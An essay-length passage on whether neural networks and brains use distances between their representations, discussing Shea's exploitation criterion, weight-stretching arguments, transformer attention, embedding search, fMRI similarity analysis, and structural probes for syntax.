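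Most networks are not linear. Many pass activations through a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and the weights after it can't undo most invertible matrices applied before it. But a researcher can still scale a unit up and its outgoing weights down, duplicate a unit and halve both sets of outgoing weights, or add units whose outgoing weights are zero. These changes preserve every output exactly, and the paper reports that they can produce a similarity table that no longer reflects the task. The activations can change even more if only the chosen labels have to stay the same. The experimenters took a network with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits, and reshaped its activations until those for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

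Ordinary training doesn't produce elephants, so something must favour more sensible arrangements. The paper considers three candidates for linear networks and finds that the distances are fixed by resistance to noise in the weights, but not by good performance on new data or resistance to noise in the inputs. In the animal example, an error of 0.1 in the second weight moves the score for "cat" from 3 to 3.1 in the original network. In the stretched network, the same error moves it from 3 to 4, which is the score for "dog". The networks that best withstand such errors have small hidden activations and small outgoing weights, and they all share one similarity table, which reflects the task.

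This gives a reason for distances between embeddings to match the structure of a task even if no component responds to them. It resembles the proposal that neurons in the visual cortex lie close together to save energy.

### Whether the stretched network is a relevant comparison

One objection is that the stretched network is a different network, and theories like Shea's are about how a particular system does its job, not only which answers it gives. Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one specific set of weights and that the geometry is a fact about those weights. They add that a researcher who wants to attribute this geometry to anything more general has to show that it is stable across training runs.

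The complaint is right that the existence of a stretched twin doesn't settle whether the original network uses its distances. The network that answers "similar" if two words lie within 2 units of each other does use distances, and it has a twin too. If we multiply the second coordinates of its vectors by 10 and have it divide them by 10 before it measures the distance, its answers stay the same. So we have to look at which quantities the original network computes.

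The animal network passes this closer inspection with its weights unchanged. If "dog" moves from (2, 2) to (−1, 5), its score is still 4 and the other two scores stay the same, but "dog" is now 5 units from "cat" and only 4 from "car". The network that compares words would no longer classify "cat" and "dog" as similar. The score for "dog" stays the same because the weights ignore the direction in which it moved. Moves in other directions do change the score, but by an amount that doesn't depend on "cat". For example, adding 1 to the first coordinate of "dog" raises its score by 1 wherever "cat" is. So the original network, like its twin, is not causally sensitive to the distance.

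### Generalisation, in the finished network and during training

A defender of distances can reply that nearby vectors get similar scores, and that this helps a network deal with new inputs. For a layer with weights w,

$$|w\cdot u-w\cdot v|\;\le\;\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert u-v\rVert$$

so two vectors that lie close together can't receive very different scores unless the weights are large. If "kitten" arrives as (2, 1.2), near "cat", its score is 3.2. Doesn't its nearness to "cat" explain why the network gets it right?

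The organisation of the embeddings helps the network handle new ones, just as an organised sign system lets bees follow a dance at a new angle. But the network computes the score for "kitten" from the coordinates of "kitten" alone, so deleting "cat" from its vocabulary would not change that score.

Training is harder to dismiss. Suppose the embeddings stay fixed while the network learns its weights by gradient descent, the standard method, which changes the weights a little after each example. To raise the score for "cat", the method adds a small multiple η of the vector for "cat" to the weights, and the score of any other word v then changes by

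$$\eta\;(x_{\text{cat}}\cdot v)$$

This is a relation between two embeddings, and it affects how the network learns. In the original network, a training step that raises the score for "cat" by 0.5 raises "dog" by 0.6 and lowers "car" by 0.1. In the stretched network, the same step raises "dog" by almost 1 and "car" by nearly 0.5. The two networks agree about every word now, but would disagree after one more training step. *Not all solutions are created equal* finds that performance on new data doesn't determine the geometry, but it doesn't consider how a network arrives at its weights, so its finding doesn't count against this point.

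During training, then, a network may well satisfy both parts of the exploitation criterion. The dot product between embeddings has systematic effects, and what the network learns about one word carries over to the right others because dot products match similarities of meaning. It seems to matter little that by the time "dog" arrives, the vector for "cat" remains only in its effect on the weights, since the place cells in a sequence don't fire together either. A better reason for caution is that the relation has this role only while the weights are changing. Once training stops, the layer multiplies each new vector by fixed weights, and its embeddings are an organised set of signs.

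### What a transformer compares

Large language models do more than score one vector at a time. They are transformers, a design that *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) describes step by step. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token in an embedding table to get one vector for each position in the text. A series of blocks then updates these vectors. Attention blocks move information between positions, and feed-forward blocks work on each position separately. Between blocks, a normalisation step divides each vector by its length. At the end, an output matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every possible next token. Two of these steps, attention and the output scoring, compute a relation between vectors.

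An attention head multiplies the vector at one position by a query matrix $W_Q$, multiplies the vector at another by a key matrix $W_K$, and takes the dot product of the results:

$$s_{ij}=(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)=x_i^\top M x_j,\qquad M=W_Q^\top W_K$$

*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) calls i the destination and j the source. The scores for a destination are converted into proportions, which determine how much it takes from each source. The model is therefore causally sensitive to a relation between two vehicles. This relation is a bilinear form, whose matrix M the model has learned.

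A bilinear form can behave very differently from a distance, which is the same in both directions, never negative, and smallest between a thing and itself. If M makes the score equal to the first coordinate of the destination times the second coordinate of the source, then "cat" gives "dog" a score of 4, while "dog" gives "cat" only 2. "Cat" also gives itself 2, less than it gives "dog", and "car" gives itself −1. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, proves that for a broad class of query and key matrices, the symmetric part of the form, which treats both positions alike, is positive in as many independent directions as it is negative, and zero in the rest.

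The two vectors also belong to positions in the current text. If the text contains "cat" but not "dog", attention never uses the table's entry for "dog". After the first block, the vector at the position of "cat" also contains information from the words before it, so it is no longer just the entry for "cat". A particular head could still compare vectors by closeness. If M were the identity matrix and all the vectors had the same length, the nearest source would get the highest score. Whether a given head does something like this is an empirical question. A later case, about where a model breaks a line, depends on a comparison between two vectors.

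The output step computes the dot product of the final vector h with an output vector $g(y)$ for each token y. If h is (1, 1), and the output vectors for "cat", "dog" and "car" are the three old vectors in the table above, the scores are again 3, 4 and 0. "Dog" scores highest because its vector is longer, even though h is 1 unit from "cat" and 1.41 from "dog". As *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) points out, these scores can be negative, so the model still has to convert them into probabilities.

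This step compares the context with each token, not the tokens with one another. The stretching argument applies here too. Replacing h with Ah and each output vector g with $A^{-\top}g$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped, leaves every dot product the same. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives the converse. If two models of this type assign the same probabilities to every token in every context, and their vectors vary enough to fill the space, then an invertible matrix relates one model's vectors to the other's. But Nielsen and colleagues also construct pairs of models whose predictions are arbitrarily close, but not identical, for which no matrix comes close to turning one model's vectors into the other's. They also found substantially different vectors in image classifiers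 that performed about equally well.

Some models, including GPT-2, do bring two entries of the embedding table together, because they use the same table for input and output. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) describes a direct pathway from a token's embedding to the output scores that bypasses all the blocks. With a shared table and no normalisation, this pathway would add the dot product of the entries for "cat" and "dog" to the score for "dog" whenever "cat" was the last word, so the score would depend on a relation between the two embeddings. The dot product's match with similarity of meaning probably doesn't help the model predict the next word, though, because words that resemble "cat" aren't especially likely to come right after it.

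### Where the stretching argument stops

Elsewhere in a transformer, the normalisation step limits which changes to the vectors later weights can undo. Stretching the second coordinate changes the lengths of different words' vectors by different factors, and once the model has divided each vector by its length, no single set of later weights could undo the stretch for every word. Ashkboos and colleagues prove that rotations and reflections leave the model's output unchanged, as long as all the weights that read from or write to these vectors change to match. They used this to rotate Meta's Llama 2 70B into a form from which they could remove up to a quarter of the parameters while keeping 99% of its performance on a set of test tasks. *ARO* (2026) stresses that the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix must all share the same rotation.

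Rotations and reflections preserve distances, so the distance between two embeddings is less arbitrary in a real transformer than in the animal network. But normalisation measures the length of one vector at a time, and a component that depends on lengths needn't respond to the distance between two vectors. As in the second recommender model, the distances are fixed even though no step compares the vectors.

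An attention head allows much more freedom. Yao and colleagues note that a matching change to the keys can offset any invertible change to the queries, so the angle between two keys can vary while the model's outputs stay the same. Rotary position encoding, a common way of marking word order, reduces this freedom, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also observes, but Yao and colleagues show that some of it remains.

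Some networks do compute Euclidean distances. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) replaces the dot product at the output with the straight-line distance between the final vector and a learned vector for each class, and the network chooses the class whose vector is nearest. With h at (1, 1), such a layer would choose "cat" over "dog". The class vectors tend to end up at the centre of their class's examples. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) extends the method to other distance measures, on both images and text. A layer like this is causally sensitive to the distance between an input and a class, but the network still never computes the distance between two classes.

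### Embedding models and the programs that search them

Embedding models built for search are a more difficult case. Such a model turns a text into a single vector, so that a search program can find relevant documents by looking for vectors close to that of the user's query. Training compares vectors directly. In contrastive training, a typical loss for a query vector q, a matching document p⁺ and a batch of documents $p_j$ that includes p⁺ is

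$$\ell=-\log\frac{\exp(q\cdot p^{+}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot p_j/\tau)}$$

where τ is a constant and all the vectors have length 1. The loss falls as the query moves towards its match and away from the other documents.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, uses such models to answer Steck and colleagues. The trouble they found, he argues, comes from training with unrestricted dot products and computing cosines afterwards. Scaling the finished vectors to length 1 doesn't help, because whatever stretch training happened to settle on is still there in their directions. If the vectors have length 1 throughout training, a stretch would break that rule, and the freedom disappears. (The vectors must point in enough different directions for this to hold, a condition that Bouhsine's proof passes over too quickly.) For such vectors, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance also rank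 neighbours identically, because

$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2=2\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

where θ is the angle between u and v. Steck and colleagues themselves suggest training on cosine similarity as one remedy.

So the distances are well defined, and training has shaped them for comparison, but the finished model takes one text and returns one vector. A separate program, often built on a library such as FAISS, stores the document vectors, measures each one's distance from the query and returns the nearest. If its index held the three animal vectors, a search for "cat" would return "dog" before the stretch and "car" after it. The readout layer could make up for the stretch with a smaller weight, but a program that only measures distance has no weights to adjust.

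Whether the distances are used therefore depends on what counts as the system. The embedding model alone doesn't use them, but the search service as a whole does. Its program responds to the distance between a query and a document, and the service finds the right documents because short distances go with similar subject matter. On Shea's account, finding the right documents counts as the service's task because its designers built it for that purpose and it can find them for many different queries. Shea gives an example with the same structure, in which a teacher marks each name on a class list with a colour that shows the pupil's last test score. Someone who looks up one pupil needs only one colour, but someone who sorts the class into pairs with very different scores uses the relation between colours. Shea also allows that a relation can become exploitable when later processing changes to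 respond to it, even if the vehicles stay the same.

The software that runs a language model can also use relations that the model itself does not. Models store the keys of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and KeyDiff, a method that Yao and colleagues discuss, saves memory by discarding some of these keys according to the cosine similarities between them. Attention never compares two keys, but with KeyDiff those similarities determine which earlier tokens the model can still attend to. Two models that would otherwise give identical outputs may therefore discard the keys of different tokens.

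Adding a program can turn an unused relation into a used one when the program's comparisons help the system do its task. A search service, for example, returns better documents because its program measures distances, and a developer can test how much those distances contribute. *GLARE* (2024), which describes a system that matches legal appeals to established themes, responds to the warning from Steck and colleagues by trying both cosine similarity and BM25, an older method that ranks texts by the words they share. A similarity analysis run by a researcher does not make a relation used in this way, because the researcher learns something from it but the network would sort, score or predict just as well without it.

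## Similarity judgements and distances between brain activity patterns

Unlike the sorting network and the animal-scoring layer, people can say how alike two objects are. To do so, the brain normally has to bring information about both objects together. It could do this by comparing the activity patterns that the objects evoke, in which case it would be using a distance between the patterns.

### Position in neural state space

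Shea names Paul Churchland as the leading philosophical proponent of the idea that distances between brain activity patterns matter to how mental representations work. On Churchland's view, a pattern's content depends on where it lies among other patterns in a neural state space, which is an activation space whose axes are the firing rates of neurons. For example, the pattern for cats is about cats partly because it lies near the pattern for dogs and far from the pattern for cars.

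In the 1990s Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this view assumes what it is meant to explain. No two people have the same neurons, so before we can say that two people's patterns for cats occupy the same position, we have to match the axes of their state spaces. If we match them by what they stand for, such as size or furriness, we need a separate account of how the axes got their content. Churchland replied in 1998 that we can ignore the axes and check whether the distances among one person's patterns match those among the other's. He relied on work by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who had compared artificial networks of different sizes in this way. Similarity analysis now makes much the same comparison. Churchland's reply explains how two brains could share a structure, but not whether either brain uses it.

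Researchers have since found many matches between brain patterns and the world, in recordings from monkeys' neurons and in scans of people watching films. Most human studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Shea warns that such a match doesn't imply that the brain computes with the similarities, even if they predict reaction times or a weaker response to repeated stimuli.

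Distances between brain activity patterns can match similarities in meaning even when people are not asked to compare anything. In *Representation of Semantic Similarity in the Left Intraparietal Sulcus*, 46 people looked at pictures of musical instruments and vehicles while in a scanner. The researchers estimated how similar the objects were in meaning from lists of features that more than 1,000 people had helped to compile. In one part of the left parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, objects with similar meanings evoked similar patterns, and visual resemblance did not account for this. Each pattern could have been informative by itself, without the brain comparing it with any other.

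### Predicting one person's judgements

Shea cites a 2014 study by Ian Charest and colleagues as a case in which the brain probably does use the distances. Participants saw photographs of things that mattered to them, such as their own car or bicycle, and of unfamiliar things. Each person's activity patterns in the inferior temporal cortex, a region that helps us recognise objects, predicted the peculiarities of that person's similarity judgements. *Do you see what I see* (2014), an account of the study by the researchers' institute, the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, suggests that doctors might one day use such measurements to follow how a patient's subjective world changes during treatment.

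The individual differences matter because almost any two people will agree that a cat is more like a dog than like a car. If a brain region and a set of judgements both reflect this, they will correlate even if the judgements don't depend on that region. A stricter test is whether a person's patterns predict that person's judgements better than they predict other people's. We can measure this by subtracting one average correlation from another:

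$$i=\bar r_{\text{own}}-\bar r_{\text{others}}$$

Suppose Maya's activity patterns for her bicycle and her car are the closest together, those for her bicycle and her dog are a little further apart, and those for her car and her dog are the furthest apart. If she ranks the three pairs from most to least alike in the same order, the rank correlation between her patterns and her ranking is 1. Tom agrees that the car and the dog are the least alike but thinks the bicycle is more like the dog than like the car. The correlation between Maya's patterns and Tom's ranking is 0.5, so the index for this pair of people is also 0.5.

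*Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities* applies the same reasoning to objects within a single category, where the differences are finer. People had stable individual activity patterns in every region the researchers examined. In two regions further along the visual pathway, the perirhinal cortex and part of the entorhinal cortex, these patterns also predicted how similar each person found the objects. Finding a stable arrangement of patterns peculiar to one person therefore does not by itself show that the arrangement is linked to that person's similarity judgements.

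Shea concludes that people probably judge similarity by the distance between activity patterns. He supposes that when someone sees two pictures in succession, some process measures the distance between the two patterns, and the person calls the pictures similar if it is small. The task lends support to this because judging a pair requires a process that takes account of both pictures, whereas someone deciding whether a picture shows an animal can deal with one picture at a time. A person could answer from memory that dolphins are like whales, but few people will have a remembered answer for a pair such as their own bicycle and a stranger's dog.

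However, the task doesn't show which two things the brain compares. Maya's brain might first extract a few facts about each object from its pattern in the inferior temporal cortex, for example that it has wheels and belongs to her, and then compare those facts in another region. The patterns would still predict her judgements, even though no process responded to the distance between them. Correlations between patterns and judgements, even those specific to one person, are therefore consistent with the brain comparing either the patterns or facts extracted from them.

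Success relevance is also hard to establish, because the exploitation criterion needs a task at which the system can succeed or fail. If Maya finds her bicycle more like her car than like her dog, it is hard to see how she could be wrong. Shea therefore adds the assumption that people have received feedback on their judgements. The standard could be objective, such as length, or it could be how people in general experience the objects, as when several people have to agree on a colour scheme. It can't be the individual's own responses. So the idiosyncrasies that make Charest's study good evidence about the source of the judgements do little to show that distances between patterns lead to success.

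### Birds with long legs and long necks

In Shea's other example, a 2016 study by Alexandra Constantinescu and colleagues, the task did have right answers. The stimuli were silhouettes of birds that varied in leg length and neck length, so each bird was a point on a plane. According to Shea, people who had to morph one bird into another showed that they had learned this space. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* describes the task they did in the scanner. They had already learned that certain birds went with certain Christmas symbols. On each trial they watched a bird change shape for one second, imagined it changing in the same way for another four, and then chose a symbol. To choose correctly, they had to work out where the change would lead.

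Shea says that people's grasp of the space corresponded to a similarity space in their brain activity. That is not quite what the scans measured. The researchers were looking for signs of grid cells, neurons that fire at many locations arranged in a regular triangular lattice as an animal moves around. In people, as *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations* explains, researchers look for an fMRI signal that depends on the direction of movement and repeats every 60 degrees. A simple model is

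$$s(\theta)=s_0+a\cos\big(6(\theta-\varphi)\big)$$

where θ is the direction of movement, φ is the orientation of the lattice, and $s_0$ and a are constants. In the bird space, direction is the ratio in which the legs and neck change. Let φ be 0, and let 0 degrees mean that only the legs grow. At 30 degrees the neck grows too, a little more than half as fast as the legs, and the signal falls from its highest value to its lowest. At 180 degrees the legs shrink, which is the opposite change, and the signal is back at its highest. Similar changes can therefore produce very different signals, and opposite changes the same one.

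The study supports the idea that people have something like a map of the birds, which they may use as a rat uses its place cells. It doesn't show that people judge two birds to be alike because the patterns for those birds are close together. The signal reappeared in sessions more than a week apart, but *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?* cautions that fMRI doesn't measure the firing of neurons directly. It adds that evidence of such codes in the higher regions of the cortex comes only from human scans, in tasks with very few features.

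A grid-like signal may also have little to do with what people are doing at the time. In *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps but lags rapid behavioral transfer*, people had to apply what they had learned to a rotated map. The signal in the parietal cortex also rotated, but only after people's behaviour had adapted, which suggests that their first responses to the rotated map depended on something else.

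Signals that track distance are more closely connected with judgement. In *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* (Ma and Kragel, 2026), people followed changes in emotion through morphing faces and sequences of phrases. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, showed a grid-like signal that was independent of the participants' behaviour, while distance-related signals in the same region predicted their judgements from trial to trial. In *The neural representation of absolute direction during mental navigation in conceptual spaces*, people compared word meanings, and several regions responded less when the direction from one meaning to the other was repeated. In two of the regions with the strongest effects, the response also correlated most closely with how well people made the comparisons. These findings concern relations and come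 from tasks that need them, so they are better evidence of use than a match found during passive viewing. But neither study altered a relation to see whether the judgements changed.

### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists also train classifiers on brain activity, much as researchers train probes on a network's activations. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue against what they call the "decoder's dictum", the claim that decoding information from activity patterns is strong evidence that the patterns represent it. Defenders of the dictum usually argue that a linear classifier adds up weighted signals, as a single neuron could, so if the classifier can extract the information, the brain can too.

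Ritchie and colleagues reply that even a linear classifier will use any difference that separates the conditions, including differences the brain does not use. For example, classifiers can decode the tilt of a striped pattern from the primary visual cortex. Neurons there do represent tilt, in columns about 2 mm apart, but a typical voxel is wider than that, and researchers disagree about how the decoding works. The classifier may be relying on small chance differences in how the voxels sample the columns, on biases in the retinotopic map, or on responses to the edges of the stimulus. In another study, a classifier identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from V5/MT, although V5/MT is specialised for motion. Failures to decode can be equally misleading. Researchers could not decode the identity of faces from fMRI scans of certain regions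 in macaques, yet single-neuron recordings show that those regions represent it strongly.

The evidence is stronger when the decoded information is linked to behaviour. Ritchie and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had to tell shapes apart. The category of a shape could be decoded both from early visual areas and from a later one, the lateral occipital cortex. In the later area, though, it could be decoded only on trials when people answered correctly, so errors may have arisen when the information there was poor. Ritchie and colleagues still don't think a correlation with behaviour is enough, because a region can carry information that correlates with what the brain uses, but in a form that other regions would have to transform before anything could act on it.

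Ritchie and colleagues are more hopeful about distances, because psychologists have long explained people's choices by distances in a "psychological space" reconstructed from similarity judgements. If such a model also predicts behaviour when researchers apply it to activity patterns, it provides a hypothesis about how the brain uses those patterns. This is close to Shea's demand for an algorithm that runs on the vehicles and the relation between them. Ritchie and colleagues say that the existing studies suggest how to proceed but are not sufficient.

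### Distance from a boundary

Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, tested one such model across much of the brain. A linear classifier divides the space of patterns with a flat boundary, and the distance of a pattern x from it is

$$D(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where w and b are the classifier's weights and constant. Patterns near the boundary are ambiguous. So if the brain categorises objects in the way the classifier does, people should take longer over objects whose patterns lie near the boundary.

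The researchers analysed two sets of scans, each from 15 people, who had looked at 92 objects in one case and 118 in the other while doing an unrelated task. For each distinction, such as animate versus inanimate, 50 other people categorised the same pictures online as fast as they could. The researchers then moved through the brain, training a classifier on each small cluster of voxels and checking whether distance from its boundary predicted the online reaction times. These are the results for the distinctions they could decode:

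| Scans | Distinction | Voxels where it was decodable | Voxels where distance predicted reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 objects | animate or inanimate | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| 92 objects | human or animal | 4,863 | 0 for either |
| 92 objects | face or body | 10,661 | 226 for faces, 0 for bodies |
| 118 objects | animate or inanimate | 8,824 | 2,015 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
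| 118 objects | food or not food | 1,092 | 0 for food, 154 for not food |

The voxels that predicted reaction times for animate objects lay mainly in the middle and later stages of the visual system. Grootswagers and colleagues say only that the information in these voxels is in a suitable format for the brain to use, and that finding out whether the brain does use it will require interventions such as magnetic stimulation. They don't conclude that the information elsewhere is unused, since the brain might use it for a different task or read it out in a way their model doesn't capture.

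Even if an intervention confirmed the model, it would not show that the brain uses distances between patterns. In the model, the brain categorises each object using D(x), which depends only on that object's pattern and a fixed boundary. In the sorting network, the boundary is the line where the two numbers are equal. "Town" lies 2.1 units from it and "city" 1.4, and neither distance depends on where the other word is.

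An intervention could in principle separate the two possibilities. Shifting the patterns for two objects by the same amount in the same direction leaves the distance between them unchanged but can move both across a category boundary. If similarity judgements are based on the straight-line distance between the patterns, such a shift should change how people categorise the objects but not how similar they judge them to be. Magnetic stimulation affects too many neurons at once to produce this shift.

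### What similarity analysis can rule out

Similarity analysis does show limits on what information the brain could be using. If two objects evoke identical patterns in a region, a process that gets its information only from that region cannot treat them differently. If the patterns are merely close together, a linear readout needs large weights to separate them, and those weights also amplify noise. The analysis therefore helps show which information is usable, which Baker and colleagues distinguish from the information a system uses. Some neuroscientists start from a stronger assumption. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), for instance, interpret activity patterns as having the function of conveying information about the world, citing Shea.

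In a recent defence, *Meaning from matching* (2025), Mamak and Miłkowski try to explain why the method finds what it does. They describe a correspondence as a link between two classifications. For example, photographs can be classified by whether they show something animate, and brain patterns by which cluster they belong to. The match is perfect if a photograph shows something animate exactly when the pattern it evokes lies in a particular cluster. Real matches are partial, so the definition requires the link to hold only for some items and some types. That condition is very weak by itself, so the account depends mostly on how close the match is. Mamak and Miłkowski add that one pattern can belong to several classifications at once, such as shape for one process and motion for another, and that a brain can detect errors by checking these against each other.

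Mamak and Miłkowski's main evidence is that the patterns cluster into meaningful categories. In both humans and macaques, patterns in the inferior temporal cortex separate animate from inanimate things, and the human patterns divide further into groups such as faces and limbs. They argue that we would have no reason to expect this if neural codes were arbitrary, like addresses in a computer's memory. They compare a scan to a low-resolution instrument, which can still detect real structure.

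These are good reasons to think the clusters are real, but neural codes, like bee dances, can be far from arbitrary without the brain comparing any two patterns. In the linear networks described earlier, resistance to noise in the weights was enough to make distances reflect the task. Mamak and Miłkowski accept a version of the exploitation criterion. They write that resemblance is not sufficient for representation, and that later mechanisms that detect error must exploit the content. They admit that similarity analysis can show this only to a limited extent. Their condition is stricter than Shea's in one way, since they doubt that a frog's bug detectors represent anything if the frog can't register that it has swallowed a dummy.

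### Similarities between experiences

Some theories of consciousness give similarity a central place. Sascha Fink, Lukas Kob and Holger Lyre proposed in 2021 that the brain activity underlying a kind of experience must preserve the structure of similarities among the experiences. Brain activity can meet this condition even if no process measures the distance between two activity patterns.

Shea's claim about similarity judgements concerns patterns of neural activity, not experiences. He says that a relation between two patterns can represent that two objects are alike even if the person does not experience them as alike. Inferring a represented likeness from an experienced one is also risky. Researchers usually have to ask people to compare their experiences to find out which ones resemble each other, and a brain that compares two patterns when someone asks may not do so the rest of the time.

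## Sentence structure in the distances between word vectors

A transformer's attention heads can combine the vectors for two different words, so a language model, unlike the animal-scoring layer, could use a distance between them. Researchers have found distances that would be useful because they match the grammar of the sentence, but it is much less clear whether any model uses them.

### The structural probe

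Linguists often describe the grammar of a sentence with a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "dogs chase small cats", "dogs" and "cats" both depend on "chase", and "small" depends on "cats". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "dogs" is one step from "chase" and three steps from "small".

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018. Their structural probe is a matrix B, chosen so that for any two words i and j in a sentence

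$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\approx d(i,j)$$

where $h_i$ is the vector for word i at some layer and d(i, j) is the tree distance. Gradient descent finds the B with the smallest average gap between the two sides, over thousands of newspaper sentences with known trees. The language model's own training involved no trees.

Suppose a model's vectors are (1, 0, 0, 5) for "dogs", (0, 0, 0, 0) for "chase", (0, 1, 1, 2) for "small" and (0, 1, 0, 5) for "cats". The last number reflects what the words mean, and it is the same for the two animals. Let B keep only the first three numbers.

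| Pair | Steps in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, chase | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| chase, cats | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| small, cats | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| dogs, cats | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| chase, small | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| dogs, small | 3 | 12 | 3 |

To turn distances into a tree, Hewitt and Manning connect all the words using the set of links with the smallest total length. Before B is applied, this links "dogs" to "cats", "chase" to "small" and "small" to "cats", and only the last link is right. After B is applied, all three links are right. Hewitt and Manning say only that squared distances worked better in practice than plain ones, but the example suggests a reason. Each link in the tree has its own axis, and by Pythagoras's theorem squared lengths along separate axes add up, just as steps along a path do.

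The main score is the percentage of correct links in sentences that B was not fitted to:

| What the tree comes from | Correct links |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors before they take in any context | 26.8% |
| No vectors: each word linked to the next | 48.9% |
| Averages of those word vectors, with nearby words counting more | 51.7% |
| A network layer like ELMo's with random weights | 59.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
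| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

So B can't parse just any vectors it receives, and training gave ELMo and BERT something that random weights lack. Although the vectors in BERT-large have 1,024 dimensions, letting B keep more than 64 or 128 brought no further improvement. A second probe, for depth, matches the squared length of $Bh_i$ to the number of steps between word i and the top of the tree. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) still uses this method, fitting 64-dimensional structural probes throughout a model.

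A language model could use these distances to find the subject of a verb. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an article that accompanied the paper, gives the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" is next to "was" but four steps from it in the tree, while "chef" is one step away. A model that used tree distance would select "chef" as the subject and could then produce the correct verb form, "was" rather than "were". If a model did this, the match between its distances and the tree would help explain its success, as the exploitation criterion requires.

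### Whose metric the probe measures

In the example, the tree was not visible in the model's own distances and appeared only when the researchers supplied B. Hewitt and Manning say their method finds "the distance on the original space that best fits the tree metrics". They search a large family of distances for the one closest to a tree they already have. The search uses the vectors but not the weights of the layers that process them next, and nothing in it favours a distance that the model itself computes.

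The stretching argument makes the difficulty clearer. If an invertible matrix C turns every vector h into Ch, the matrix $BC^{-1}$ gives exactly the same probe distances as before, because

$$(BC^{-1})(Ch_i-Ch_j)=B(h_i-h_j)$$

The probe avoids the problem that Steck and colleagues found with cosine similarity because it uses its own metric. But this means it could find the same tree in two models whose own distances have almost nothing in common.

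A high score shows that each vector contains numbers that place its word in the tree, since $Bh_i$ depends only on word i. In the example, the second number is 1 for "small" and "cats", which make up the object of the sentence, and 0 for the other two words. A later layer could use this number to identify "small" as part of the object without comparing it with anything. The vectors would then be an organised sign system, like the bees' dances, and the distances between them would follow from what each vector indicates separately.

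Other methods can also get a tree out of the same vectors. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compares the structural probe with a more traditional parser with equally few parameters. The parser found more correct links in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 percentage points in English, though the probe did better on a second measure. In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) built parsers on top of GPT-2 that read a sentence word by word and decide at each step whether to link the two most recent pieces. One based its decisions on distances and depths computed after applying a learned B. Another passed the two vectors to a small neural network, which could combine them in any way, and it parsed better. Eisape and colleagues had expected this because the second parser makes weaker assumptions, so the result is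 only mild evidence against distances. They conclude that GPT-2's own parsing may be "stack-based but not necessarily geometry-based".

On the other hand, the probe's distances also reflect a regularity in the vectors that it was not trained to find. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, applied structural probes to 13 language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They used questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" The second pronoun is one step from the last verb in all three trees, so a probe that had learned only tree distance would give the same result each time. In most layers of every model, the probe distance was longer in the "expect" questions than in the "see" questions, and shortest in the "think" questions. The differences were roughly 5–20% of the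 distance in the "see" questions. Chen and Chin suggest, as one possible explanation, that the models group words into the clause-like units of a theory by Noam Chomsky.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control tasks that check whether a probe has simply learned the task itself. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang assign each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, and the word keeps that tag in every sentence. For finding dependency links, they choose at random whether each word always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The vectors can't contain these answers, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

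| Task, using ELMo's first layer | Probe | Real task | Random task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency links | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency links | small neural network | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The two part-of-speech probes are almost equally accurate, but much more of the neural network's accuracy comes from its ability to memorise. For dependency links, the neural network did slightly better on the random rules than on real grammar. The bilinear probe is the most similar of these to the structural probe, because both score pairs of vectors with one learned matrix, but even its selectivity is low.

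Control tasks answer part of the question about B. If a probe does well on real trees and badly on random ones, the information about the tree comes from the vectors. But selectivity does not measure what later layers do with that information. A highly selective probe could still recover word frequency from the sorting network, which does not use it. A control task also cannot show that the model measures distance with B rather than another matrix, or that it measures distance at all.

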